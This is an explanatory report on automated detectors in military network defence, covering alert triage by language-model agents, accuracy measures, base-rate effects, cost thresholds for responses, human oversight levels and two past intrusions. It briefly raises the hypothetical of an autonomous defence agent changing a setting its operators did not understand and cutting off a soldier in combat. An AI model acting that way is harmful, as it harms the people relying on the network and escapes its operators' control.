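# Automated detectors in military cyber defence: accuracy thresholds, false alarms and human oversight of alerts

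## What automated detectors do on military networks

Armed forces depend on computer networks to pass orders, move supplies, treat the wounded and connect sensors to weapons. Other states and criminals try to enter those networks to steal information, or to wait inside until disruption would do the most harm. No staff could read all the traffic, so defenders rely on detectors, software that examines records of activity and raises an alert when an event may be part of an attack. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches a network, judges its alerts and starts the response. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from a US non-profit that runs government research centres, describes the SOC as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents.

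### From a login to a response

A web server recorded 286 failed attempts to log in as a user called daryl. The case comes from attack data that Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, used for an experiment at the University of Oslo and Norway's defence research institute.

Detection starts with sensors, which record activity on the network. When a login fails, for example, the server logs the attempt and network devices record the connections that carried it. Software does the recording, but people decide where the sensors go. In *Cybersecurity Activities Support Procedures* (2023), the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War, requires round-the-clock access to data from its network sensors.

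A detector then reads the records and flags the burst, using either a rule about repeated failures or a model of normal traffic. The resulting alert may contain very little information. For their experiment, Eilertsen and colleagues invented an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour", because detectors that look for unusual activity often supply no more than that. The detector runs unattended, but people choose its rules and its confidence threshold, the score above which it raises an alert.

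Triage is the first decision about an alert, whether to dismiss it or pass it on. Many SOCs give this work to their most junior analysts, who look for an innocent explanation, such as a script that keeps retrying an expired password. Software can now do part of this work. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a wrongly closed alert may receive no further review, which lets a real attack continue, while needless escalation uses up analysts' attention.

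If the alert is not dismissed in triage, an investigator searches other logs to find out whether any attempt succeeded and what the account did next. Analysts traditionally write these searches themselves, but software based on language models can now write and run many of them. On a US military network, somebody must also assign the incident to an official category and report it. Under the DoD manual, only the department's own organisations may do these two tasks, though contractors may carry out the initial triage. This rule does not specify whether a person or a program does the work.

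The response might be to lock daryl's account, block the source address or isolate the server. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the defence of US military networks, described another response to senators in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Defense of the Department of Defense Information Network* (2025). Each user holds a digital certificate that admits them to the network, and if the logs show something anomalous, "we can revoke that certificate on the spot". He did not specify whether a person or software does this. The DoD manual is more definite about malicious software. It calls for "automated pre-approved actions", which a person approves in advance and software carries out when a detector finds the malware.

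### Kinds of detector

Signature matching compares activity with patterns known from earlier attacks, such as a string of characters in a web request or the fingerprint of a malicious file. Its alerts are specific and may identify the vulnerability that the attacker tried to use. However, a previously unseen attack has no signature to match. Legitimate activity can also match a rule, producing an alert that security staff call a benign trigger. In the data that Tsegai and colleagues used, one rule fired on successful logins to a mail server, and all 433 of its alerts in their sample were harmless.

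Anomaly detection builds a statistical model of normal activity and flags whatever departs from it. It can therefore catch new kinds of attack, but its alerts are vaguer and it sometimes mistakes unusual activity for hostile activity. Such mistakes may matter more to armed forces than to most companies, because a unit's network traffic changes suddenly when it deploys or begins an exercise.

Trained classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled as attack or harmless, then score each new event. Raising the confidence threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. A classifier is also limited by its examples, which seldom come from the network it will protect. In practice, defenders combine methods. The DoD manual requires signature tools for known malware and heuristic tools, which apply looser rules, for variants that signatures miss. In his *Statement for the Record*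 (2026) to the Senate, Stanton said that the department also uses artificial intelligence to identify and block previously unknown malware, but he did not specify the method.

Language-model agents usually start from an alert that another detector has raised. A language model is software trained on large amounts of text; as an agent, it also runs searches and uses the results to choose its next step. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, contrast these agents with older monitoring, which applies fixed rules and thresholds to fixed streams of data. An agent can fetch further logs or widen the search to related users and machines. Official guidance is out of date. NIST, the US standards institute, published its *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* in 2007, well over a decade before such agents existed, and retired a 2012 draft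 revision without finishing it.

In the Norwegian experiment, a language model receives the alert and a summary of the network logs. It selects up to four prepared searches, may write one of its own, and must choose keywords for a search of the text logs. Ordinary code runs the searches within set limits. In a second call, the model summarises the results. In a third, it returns a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or requests one more round. In daryl's case, the verdict cited the 286 failures that the original alert had left out.

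Eilertsen and colleagues ran this procedure 100 times with each of four small models. On the attack logs, no model returned a malicious verdict when given only the alert and the summary. With the searches, the models returned one in 81 to 100 per cent of runs. On logs from a quiet period, they returned a malicious verdict in only 2 of 400 runs, although one model answered "uncertain" every time. All the runs used the same two half-hour windows, so the figures are better evidence of the models' consistency than of how they would perform on other attacks.

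Agents can also dismiss alerts too early. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common agent designs, and when the searches returned no records, four of the five dismissed at least 88 per cent of attack alerts. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. Their system, AIDA, divides the work among four agents. One plans the searches and proposes a decision, a second runs the searches, a third looks for objections independently of the first agent's reasoning, and a fourth makes the final decision, requiring stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it.

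### Four outcomes and what they measure

A detector can raise an alert or not, whether or not the event is part of an attack, so there are four possible outcomes. The table below gives their usual names, which also appear in InformIT's introductory text *Intrusion Detection Overview*. The counts are for AIDA, calculated from the totals and rates that Tsegai and colleagues published. The events in their test were 1,247 alerts, so "alert raised" here means that AIDA escalated the case to an analyst.

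| | Attack | Harmless activity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert raised** | True positive: 218 | False alarm (false positive): 12 | 230 |
| **No alert raised** | Missed intrusion (false negative): 7 | True negative: 1,010 | 1,017 |
| **Total** | 225 | 1,022 | 1,247 |

Four measures follow from the table.

- Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of attacks that raise an alert: 218 of 225, or 96.9 per cent.
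- Precision is the share of alerts that are true: 218 of 230, or 94.8 per cent. The remaining 5.2 per cent is the false share of alerts.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alert: 12 of 1,022, or 1.2 per cent.
- The base rate is the share of all examined events that belong to an attack: 225 of 1,247, or 18 per cent.

These results make the task look easier than it is. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so anyone who knew that could have sorted nearly the whole sample by rule number. Attacks are also far more common in this sample than among raw network events, and precision falls as attacks become rarer, if recall and the false positive rate stay the same. NIST (2003) warned that the same detector may have a different false positive rate on each network, and that routine monitoring and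 maintenance traffic can set off false alarms.

Published work uses "false alarm rate" for several of these quantities, so a rate is of little use without its denominator. AIDA's twelve false alarms are 1.2 per cent of harmless events but 5.2 per cent of alerts. In other papers, the phrase means the number of false alarms per hour or per day. Two studies that both divide by harmless events may still differ, because one counts packets of data and the other counts whole connections.

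### Who defends military networks

The US military's network is made up of many smaller networks. According to *JFHQ-DODIN 10 Years On*, from the military communications association AFCEA, it has 45 areas of operation, which include the services' own networks and weapons systems. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds and runs shared parts of it. The Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command (DCDC) leads the defence of the whole network and can issue orders across it. *JFHQ-DODIN elevated to subordinate unified command; renamed DoD Cyber Defense Command* (Mavica, 2025) reported that the command received its name and its present status under US Cyber Command in May 2025. Stanton heads both the agency and DCDC.

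The department's 23 cybersecurity service providers, its nearest equivalent to civilian SOCs, do much of the daily monitoring. *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, counts a much larger force of 434 organisations, with 60,763 military and civilian staff and 9,501 contractors. Most of these people do not judge alerts, since the total includes offensive units and those who keep networks running, among them 20,046 people in Air Force communications squadrons. The 14 service providers outside the armed services have 562 staff and 1,919 contractors, so contractors make up roughly three-quarters of their workforce.

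Britain's Ministry of Defence began using machine learning early and on a small scale. *Machine Learning for Cyber Defence* (2020), a post by Defence Digital, the ministry's information technology organisation, reports a first trial in 2019 on representative data, a second on real data from defence networks, and then the introduction of an initial version into live service. The one tool it describes in detail used FastText, a published text-processing algorithm, to pick out computer names from free text, so that analysts could find the same machine in several datasets without searching by hand. The tool did not detect attacks. The ministry preferred to build its own tools partly because commercial ones might be "black boxes" from which its staff would learn nothing. The post quotes favourable feedback from users but gives no figures for accuracy or time saved.

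Several conditions set these defenders apart from a company's SOC. Armed forces keep secrets on separate networks, such as the US SIPRNet, and control what passes between them. In November 2026 Stanton told a conference that data from a corps commander's area would have to cross a security appliance before entering the wider SIPRNet, according to *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026). Connections also fail, and Stanton's Senate statement includes plans for "degraded, intermittent, and denied conditions". The Navy has identified more than 3,000 positions for sailors who do network and other cyber work aboard ship. A detector that needs a central store of logs or frequent updates may not have access to them at sea.

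Much of the equipment is old. Stanton said in September 2026 that the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades (Lawrence, 2026, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*). One remedy is "zero trust", a design that checks the user and the device at every request instead of once at entry. At the 2025 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, the chairman said the department's dates for full adoption were 2030 for operational technology (the computers that control physical machinery) and 2035 for weapons systems.

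These networks also carry logistics, medical services and combat communications, which makes a mistaken response more dangerous. Stanton gave the example of an infantryman under fire whose radio depends on the network. He said an agent that changed a setting its operators did not understand might cut that soldier off, which he called "an unacceptable risk".

The attackers differ as well. GAO cites the US government's assessment that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, is seeking access to critical infrastructure that it could use to cause disruption in a crisis. An intruder with that aim benefits from staying quiet for months and from using stolen accounts, which make its activity look much like the legitimate user's.

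### In, on and out of the loop

When software can act on an alert, people can be involved to different degrees. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. For example, the software proposes locking daryl's account, and an analyst agrees or refuses. With a human on the loop, the software locks the account itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action. With the human out of the loop, no person is involved at the time, although people set the rules beforehand.

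The pre-approved actions against malware in the DoD manual can run with the human out of the loop. The US Army's planned defensive agents would put a person on the loop. *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (SC Media, 2026) reports that they will have a kill switch and an undo function. These terms are not always used strictly. In October 2026, the head of Army Cyber Command described all its agents' work as human-in-the-loop, but *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reported daily checks, which may be looser than approval of each action.

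The terms apply to single actions more than to whole systems. A program might need permission to isolate a server but not to dismiss an alert, even though dismissal is also an action, and perhaps one that nobody will review. The terms also do not measure how capable the software is. Lazer and colleagues set out a separate scale of autonomy, from programs that give one fixed answer to agents that plan and learn continuously. An agent at the top of that scale may still need a person's approval before it acts, and a simple firewall rule can block traffic without supervision.

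## How accurate a detector must be

Attacks are rare, so even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alerts than true ones. Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. A false alarm that takes five minutes of an analyst's time does far less harm than one that disconnects a headquarters. Each of these facts gives a way to calculate how accurate a detector must be.

### Why most alerts are false when attacks are rare

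The AIDA system reached its high precision on a sample rich in attacks. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the precision at any base rate. Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Attacks that raise an alert make up b × r of all events, and harmless events that raise one make up (1 − b) × f. The chance that an alert is true is therefore:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

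When attacks are rare, almost all events are harmless, so half the alerts are true when the false positive rate is about equal to the share of events that belong to attacks multiplied by the share of attacks the detector catches. If one event in 50,000 belongs to an attack, a detector with a false positive rate above 1 in 50,000 will produce mostly false alarms, even if it catches every attack.

People who estimate probabilities by intuition tend to ignore the base rate, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a medical test that is right 99 per cent of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill, a result Axelsson admits was surprising.

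Axelsson then applies the rule to a small site with a few dozen computers and one security officer, who probably has other duties. The computers write a million log records a day. Axelsson assumes two intrusions a day, each leaving ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or 1 in 50,000. Grouped in tens, the records make 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions.

If the detector catches both intrusions and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it raises about one false alarm a day alongside two true alerts, so two-thirds of its alerts are true. With a recall of 70 per cent, which Axelsson considered more realistic, precision is 58 per cent. But if the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the officer receives 100 false alarms a day, and precision falls to about 2 per cent even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that a useful detector at this site would need a false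 positive rate below 1 in 100,000. With AIDA's recall and false positive rate, only about one alert in 600 at this site would be true. This figure is only illustrative, because AIDA judges alerts that other software has already selected.

The formula is certain, but the limit of 1 in 100,000 depends on guesses. Axelsson had no measured figure for intrusions per day, and no one had yet run experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate. Axelsson relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most would lose all faith in an alarm by the time half its alerts were false.

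The accuracy a detector needs also depends on what counts as an event. Axelsson treats each intrusion as a single event that the detector either catches or misses. An intruder who uses a stolen account for months, as Volt Typhoon might, leaves traces in many events. If 50 of them each had an independent 10 per cent chance of raising an alert, the chance of at least one alert would be 99.5 per cent. In practice the chances are not independent, because a detector that cannot tell the intruder from the account's owner in one event may also fail to do so in later ones.

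Axelsson also compared the limit with published test results. Several detectors had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. The best entrant in a 1998 test funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, came close to the required performance, but the test used simulated traffic.

### How many analysts the false alarms would need

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, turned the same problem into a staffing estimate at the US Army Research Laboratory. A network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, in packets averaging 871 bytes, receives about 120 million packets an hour. If 0.37 per cent of them raise a false alarm, there are about 443,000 false alarms an hour. At five minutes per alert, an analyst can judge 12 an hour, so the network would need about 36,900 analysts on every shift, or 147,600 over four shifts. That is about twice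 GAO's count of the US military cyberspace force, including contractors.

Twenty analysts can judge 240 alerts an hour. To stay within that limit, the detector could raise a false alarm on only about 2 packets in a million, about 1/1,800 of the rate Erbacher used.

None of the inputs comes from a military network. The traffic figure dates from 2011 and comes from a study of a university campus, and the error rate comes from research on a detector for internet-connected devices. Erbacher replies that only the order of magnitude matters and that traffic has grown since. This is a fair answer about traffic volume, but it does not settle whether packets are the right unit to count. Erbacher concedes that analysis by session, meaning a whole exchange between two computers, is "less problematic".

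The 1998 DARPA test, which simulated the traffic of an Air Force base, allows a rough comparison with Erbacher's result. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, give the volume as 660,000 sessions in a day, 43 of them attempted intrusions. If 0.37 per cent of the harmless sessions raised a false alarm, analysts would receive about 102 an hour, enough work for nine people on each shift. Part of the difference from Erbacher's result reflects a smaller network, but much of it comes from counting sessions. A team of nine is plausible, but even if the detector caught all 43 attempts, fewer than 2 per cent of its alerts would be true. A manageable workload and believable alerts are therefore separate requirements.

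Working teams seem to receive far fewer alerts than Erbacher's figure of 443,000 an hour. Erbacher cites a survey by the security company FireEye in which 37 per cent of the security executives who responded, all from large companies, reported more than 10,000 alerts a month. Ten thousand a month is about 14 an hour, some 30,000 times fewer than Erbacher's figure. Erbacher takes the gap as evidence that the techniques in the research literature are unusable, but it is also evidence that real teams do not send a packet detector's output straight to people. By the survey's estimate, 64 per cent of alerts were redundant, and software can merge many of those before anyone sees them. For Erbacher's 20 analysts to cope, software would have to merge or discard enough alerts to leave one case for every 1,800 or so false alarms. Erbacher supports research into such filtering, but objects that nobody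 has validated the common claim that analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance.

DARPA commissioned a design that groups evidence in this way. In *Proposers' Day for Scalable Network Monitoring Program* (2007), DARPA sought monitoring that would use a constant or falling share of the defended network's computing power. Defense One's *DARPA network monitoring* (2008) reported that the winning contractor, BBN, would first protect the gateway between the military's unclassified network and the outside world.

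*An Architecture for Scalable Network Defense* (Strayer, Milliken and colleagues, 2009) describes BBN's system, SMITE. At one gigabit per second, the smallest packets can arrive every 500 nanoseconds. In that time an ordinary processor can make about ten reads or writes to main memory, and handling the packet uses six of them. SMITE's sensors therefore collect only simple features. A second layer of programs looks for unusual patterns across many packets and reports them as "events", which nobody sees yet. A third program groups events that are close in time or network address, proposes harmless and malicious explanations for each group, and weighs the evidence before it raises any alert.

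In a worked example of SMITE, an intruder has broken into a web server and installed file-sharing software. At 9:08 one program detects a new service on the server. An administrator might have added it, so SMITE raises no alert. By 9:10 the server is opening connections to many outside computers, which web servers rarely do. The harmless explanation no longer explains all the evidence, so SMITE alerts the operator.

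Strayer and colleagues report no false positive rate for SMITE, so their paper describes how grouping could work but doesn't show how well it did. Bayes' rule shows what grouping could achieve. If two detectors at Axelsson's site each have a recall of 70 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 1.4 per cent of the alerts from either one alone are true. If their errors are independent, an event that sets off both is an attack 91 per cent of the time, but only 49 per cent of attacks set off both. Agreement between the detectors is much weaker evidence of an attack if the same software update can set off both. Military networks pose a further difficulty because traffic may leave by one link and return by another. Strayer told Defense One that a monitor may then be "only seeing half of the data flow".

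The limit of 2 packets in a million therefore applies to the whole chain from packet to analyst. A single detector can far exceed this limit if later stages remove enough false alarms without removing alerts about real attacks.

### When acting on an alert pays

Let p be the chance that an alert is true. Acting on a false alarm does harm, C_false, such as the loss of a service that people needed. Acting on a true alert prevents harm, C_averted. On average, acting gains p × C_averted and loses (1 − p) × C_false. The gain is larger when:

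p > C_false / (C_false + C_averted)

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived the general form of this rule for any choice between two classes. Acting can therefore be right even when an attack is the less likely explanation. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because fraud would cost it much more than annoying a customer.

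Elkan also warns against measuring costs from inconsistent starting points. In a widely used set of loan data, the cost table charges the bank for refusing a good customer but not for refusing a bad one, although its cash position is the same after either refusal. The same mistake is easy to make in network defence, because disconnecting a server deprives its users of it whether or not there is an intruder. C_averted must therefore be the damage the intruder would have done, minus the harm the disconnection does.

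The next table uses invented figures for an alert suggesting that an intruder is using a staff officer's account on a brigade's command system. One unit of harm is the loss of five minutes of an analyst's time, and an intruder nobody stops would do 10,000 units of harm. For simplicity, each action in the table stops a real intruder completely.

| Action | C_false | C_averted | Act if the chance of attack exceeds |
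|---|---|---|---|
| Ask an analyst to look | 1 | 9,999 | 0.01% |
| Lock the officer's account | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Cut off the command system | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |

If the chance of attack is 20 per cent, the brigade should have an analyst check the alert and should lock the account, but it should leave the command system connected. A single threshold for all three actions would work badly. If it were 90 per cent, analysts would never see most of the alerts worth checking, and if it were 0.01 per cent, software would repeatedly disconnect the headquarters because of false alarms.

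The thresholds also depend on what the brigade is doing. In barracks at night, cutting off the command system might do only 1,000 units of harm, so it would be justified at a 10 per cent probability of an intruder. In battle it might do more than 10,000 units of harm, and would not be justified even if the intruder were certain. Commanders therefore need to be able to change the threshold for each action. The US Army's Project Griffin has adjustable thresholds.

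The real costs of a detector's errors are hard to obtain. Ulvila and Gaffney include the analyst's time and slower service for users during an investigation in the cost of a false alarm. They suggest that the cost of a missed intrusion on a critical system could include a missile launched in error. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) proposes to express labour, computing resources and attack damage in dollars, and the US Navy has used dollar figures to score detectors. Dollars work well for labour and equipment but are a poor measure of a failed operation or a death, which may be most of the cost for a military user.

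### Trading recall against false alarms

Most detectors have an adjustable confidence threshold for raising alerts. Engineers plot the results at different thresholds on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the false positive rate along the bottom and recall up the side. Lowering the threshold moves the detector up the curve, from the point where it never raises an alert and both rates are zero to the point where it raises one for every event and both are 100 per cent. A program that raised alerts at random would trace a straight diagonal between these two points, so a useful detector must lie above that line.

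Ulvila and Gaffney based one of their curves on Columbia University's entry in the 1998 DARPA test. At its strictest setting, the detector has a recall of 60 per cent and a false positive rate of 2 in 100,000. On the simulated base, it catches about 26 of the 43 attempts and raises 13 false alarms a day. At its loosest setting, it catches 31 attempts and raises 99 false alarms. The first step up from the strictest setting adds about 8 false alarms for each extra attempt caught, while the last step adds about 38.

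Loosening the setting is worthwhile as long as each extra attack caught brings fewer than C_averted divided by C_false extra false alarms. Ulvila and Gaffney used a ratio of 500, at which the loosest setting is best. At a ratio of 10, loosening should stop after the first step, where recall is 66 per cent.

The answer also depends on the base rate. At the ratio of 500, the best policy would be to ignore this detector if fewer than about one session in 15 million were an attack, and to treat every session as hostile if more than 7 in 1,000 were. Ulvila and Gaffney reject the area under the curve, a common summary of a detector's quality, as a basis for choosing between detectors because it reflects neither costs nor the base rate.

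They also combined the Columbia detector with a weaker one, modelled on an entry called EMERALD, and assumed the two made independent errors. The next table applies their figures to the simulated base, with Columbia at its loosest setting and EMERALD at 50 per cent recall and a false positive rate of 6 in 10,000.

| Which detectors raise an alert | Attacks a day | Harmless sessions a day | Chance of attack |
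|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 15.5 | 0.06 | 99.6% |
| Columbia only | 15.5 | 99 | 14% |
| EMERALD only | 6 | 396 | 1.5% |
| Neither | 6 | 659,462 | 0.001% |

Given these chances, the brigade's thresholds imply that an analyst should look at every alert, including those from EMERALD alone. Software could lock an account whenever Columbia raises an alert, whether or not EMERALD does too, but should cut off the command system only when both do. The same detectors therefore give the brigade a recall of 86 per cent for looking, 72 per cent for locking accounts and 36 per cent for cutting off the system.

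This assumes that analysts have time to examine every alert. The two detectors together produce about 532 alerts a day, but one analyst post staffed around the clock can handle 288, at 12 an hour. If the analysts took alerts in random order, they would reach about 20 of the real attacks. With the Columbia detector alone, they would have 130 alerts and could examine all 31 attacks among them. Adding a second detector could therefore reduce the number of attacks an overloaded team notices.

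Sorting the alerts solves most of this problem. If the analysts begin with Columbia's alerts and spend their remaining time on EMERALD's, they reach about 33 attacks. They still leave some 240 alerts unread, each with a 1.5 per cent chance of being an attack. The cost rule set the threshold for reading an alert at a 0.01 per cent chance of attack, but it counted only the five minutes of work involved, not the other alert that goes unread when time is short.

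### Uncertain probabilities and opponents who adapt

The cost rule requires a probability, but a detector's confidence score often isn't one. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and common type, tend to give scores too close to 0 or 1, although they usually rank cases in the right order. He recommends using trial and error to find the score that corresponds to the desired probability.

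Scores also become inaccurate when the base rate changes. Suppose a classifier learned from data in which 18 per cent of cases were attacks, as in AIDA's test, and it correctly gives an event a 90 per cent chance of being an attack. On a network where only one event in 1,000 is an attack, the same evidence supports a chance of about 4 per cent. Elkan's formula for this correction, expressed in odds, multiplies the original odds (9 to 1) by the new base odds (1 to 999) and divides by the old ones (225 to 1,022). A brigade that applied its thresholds to the uncorrected 90 per cent would disconnect its command system, although a 4 per cent chance of attack is too low to justify locking one account.

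The base-rate correction is valid only if attacks and harmless activity each look the same as before. When a unit deploys, its normal traffic also changes, and the correction cannot account for that. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* shows that if the classifier's model of the data is wrong, moving the threshold is not the best policy, and the best model depends on the costs of errors. A classifier built to alert analysts may therefore be the wrong one for cutting off a system, at any threshold.

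Sometimes staff cannot settle on one probability. If 2 per cent and 38 per cent seem equally plausible and the brigade must decide at once, it should use the average of 20 per cent, which is high enough to justify locking the account. But 2 per cent is below the threshold for that action, so a quick search that showed which estimate was right could change the decision. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* develops a related idea, in which the defender waits for further signals before responding, although a real intruder can keep working in the meantime.

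An opponent can also lower the detection rate or raise the false alarm rate in these formulas. Axelsson notes that vendors cannot keep the signatures in commercial products secret, so capable attackers will vary their methods to avoid them. A state's intelligence service can buy the same products and rehearse against them. An intruder may also train an anomaly detector to treat hostile activity as normal by introducing it gradually, or set off false alarms on purpose to use up the analysts' time. Axelsson repeats old advice about burglar alarms, which is to break in during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms and react more slowly.

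Recall in a test is an average over the attacks the testers chose. An opponent who knows the detector's weaknesses will choose the attacks it is worst at catching, so a defender should plan around the recall for those. Axelsson reports that recall in the 1998 DARPA test fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors.

### Whether one figure can serve as a standard

"Accuracy" usually means the share of all events that a detector classifies correctly. At Axelsson's site, a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.998 per cent accurate. Erbacher calls the measure "completely irrelevant" to cybersecurity because it gives each correctly ignored packet the same weight as a detected attack. This objection is sound, but he goes too far in arguing that, when only an accuracy figure is available, readers should assume that every error was a missed attack. When attacks are rare, most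 errors are false alarms. At Axelsson's site, a detector with a recall of 70 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would raise about 167 false alarms for every intrusion it missed.

The other measures fail as standards for different reasons. A detector can reach perfect recall by raising an alert for everything. In the last table, requiring both detectors to agree gives the highest precision but catches barely a third of the attacks. A false positive rate of 0.37 per cent could require nine analysts or 36,900, depending on the size of the network and on whether the detector counts sessions or packets.

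A buyer also cannot safely compare published figures. Erbacher found papers that used "false alarm rate" to mean the share of attacks missed, and a survey that ranked detectors on rates its sources had calculated with different formulas. He recommends that researchers publish the raw counts of true positives, false alarms and missed intrusions, with enough detail about the data for others to repeat the test. More broadly, Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016) write in *A Survey on Security Metrics* that the term "security metrics" has no widely accepted definition and that measuring security remains an open problem.

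Official US military requirements are more specific about what detectors must do than about how often they may err. DISA's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems Security Requirements Guide* (2025) covers detectors on Defense Department systems. One of its rules, reproduced on the website ATO Pathways, requires an alert to at least two named security officials when malware is spreading on those systems. The rule sets no limit on false alarms or missed intrusions.

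In slides on a research programme against botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices, DARPA set targets of 80, 90 and then 95 per cent "accuracy" in detecting them over three phases. These are goals for developers, not conditions for putting a detector into service, and they would be a weak standard for that purpose. If 1,000 of a million devices belonged to a botnet, a detector that was 95 per cent accurate would misclassify 50,000 of the million.

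A standard that a military user could test would need a separate requirement for each action, specifying the type of event, the attacks in the test and the base rate. For the simulated air base, the requirement for alerts might allow no more than 288 a day for each analyst's post and set a minimum recall against methods the likely opponent uses. The requirement for cutting off a command system might be that at least 90 per cent of the triggers are true. Checking this second requirement would take time, because even if every trigger in a trial proved to be a real attack, the testers would need 29 in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the detector met it.

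## What false alarms and missed intrusions have cost armed forces

The brigade's thresholds depended on invented costs. Real incidents give some idea of the true costs, although the public record covers missed intrusions much more fully than false alarms. Two of the incidents below, from 1998 and 2015, were real intrusions, although they look like false alarms at first. In 1998 US officials suspected the wrong culprit, and in 2015 defenders shut down an email system that thousands of people used. A false alarm can lead to either outcome, so both cases help to show the harm one might do.

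### A worm on classified networks, 2008

In October 2008 an analyst at the US National Security Agency (NSA) noticed software on a classified military network trying to send signals to its maker. Nakashima (2011), in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, reconstructed the case from interviews with two dozen officials and others who knew of the operation. The software, a worm called Agent.btz, copied itself onto any thumb drive plugged into an infected computer. It had reached SIPRNet and also JWICS, which carries top-secret information. The worm had appeared on a NATO government's military computers four months earlier, but the NSA could not tell how long it had been on American ones.

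The NSA was testing a remedy 22 hours after its director learned of the breach. The program answered the worm's signals with an order to shut down, and the team tried it on a separate server first in case it disrupted software that commanders in the field were using. Cleaning the networks took far longer, because staff had to take infected computers offline and reformat their drives. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) puts the whole effort at nearly 14 months. General Kevin Chilton, then head of US Strategic Command, had asked how many computers were on the network and could not get an answer in over a month.

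In November 2008 the Defense Department banned thumb drives worldwide. Officers in the field objected because many used the drives to download combat imagery and share after-action reports. The ban lasted until February 2010, about a year after new infections had subsided. Officials told Nakashima that they had found no evidence that the worm contacted its controller or sent out any secrets.

On this evidence, the response did more harm than the worm, but it was not necessarily a mistake. In October 2008 nobody knew what the worm had sent, and the infected networks held battle plans for Iraq and Afghanistan. The last year of the ban is harder to justify, though the department may have needed that time to set up other protections.

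Who made the worm is still disputed. Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote in *Defending a New Domain* (2010) that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a flash drive, which was then inserted into a laptop at a base in the Middle East. But investigators never identified the first drive, and Nakashima's sources thought someone had probably picked up the infection at an internet café in Afghanistan. Some officers who worked on the clean-up told Shachtman they doubted a hostile government was responsible. Lynn replied that the worm was "tied to a foreign intelligence service", but agreed it was not a very capable threat.

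Agent.btz was a variant of a worm that the security company Symantec had rated "Very Low" risk in 2007. That rating made sense for an ordinary office computer. A military team that sorted its alerts by such ratings would have put this worm near the bottom of the queue, even on a top-secret network.

### Intruders in the Navy's intranet, 2013

Intruders used a public website to enter the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, which had 800,000 users at 2,500 locations. Anonymous officials linked the intruders to Iran. Admiral Michael Rogers, who had led the response, told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2014) that the Navy had never publicly named a culprit.

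The Navy had been fighting the intruders since August 2013 in Operation Rolling Tide, according to FCW's *Revisiting the Navy’s blueprint for cyber operations* (2015). But in September officials told the Associated Press (2013) that the intrusion was "low-level" and had happened about two weeks before. By February 2014, The Washington Times (2014) had relayed a senior official's description of it as "a significant penetration". Senator John McCain then pointed out that officials had said in September that the intruders were gone, although they reportedly stayed until November.

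It is unclear how long the Navy took to notice the intruders. Gallagher (2014) dates their entry to August 2012, but the Navy's official account to the Senate, *Statement of Vice Admiral Jan E. Tighe* (Tighe, 2015), places the intrusion in late summer 2013. Gallagher also says the intruders stayed for nearly four months, until November, which fits the official account if 2012 is an error for 2013. In that case, the Navy noticed them within weeks. The length of the Navy's operation is a poor guide to how hard the intruders were to remove. Rogers told senators that he had deliberately chosen a broader and longer effort over immediate removal, to force changes in how the Navy ran its networks.

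Repairs cost about $10 million, or roughly $12 for each user, and the Navy took the whole network down twice. Tighe reported that this operation and other security work had led the Navy to make or propose nearly $1 billion of investment through 2020. The intrusion accounts for only part of that sum, and the money bought protection that the Navy arguably needed anyway.

Officials said the intruders had stolen no data, but Brian Wallace, a researcher at the security company Cylance, told FCW that they had copied diagrams of the web portals between the unclassified and classified parts of the network. Cylance had recovered files from the hackers' servers with timestamps that matched the break-in, so its claim deserves some weight. The intruders had destroyed nothing, but Rogers was most concerned that they could have. He asked senators, "what if they had decided that was their intent?"

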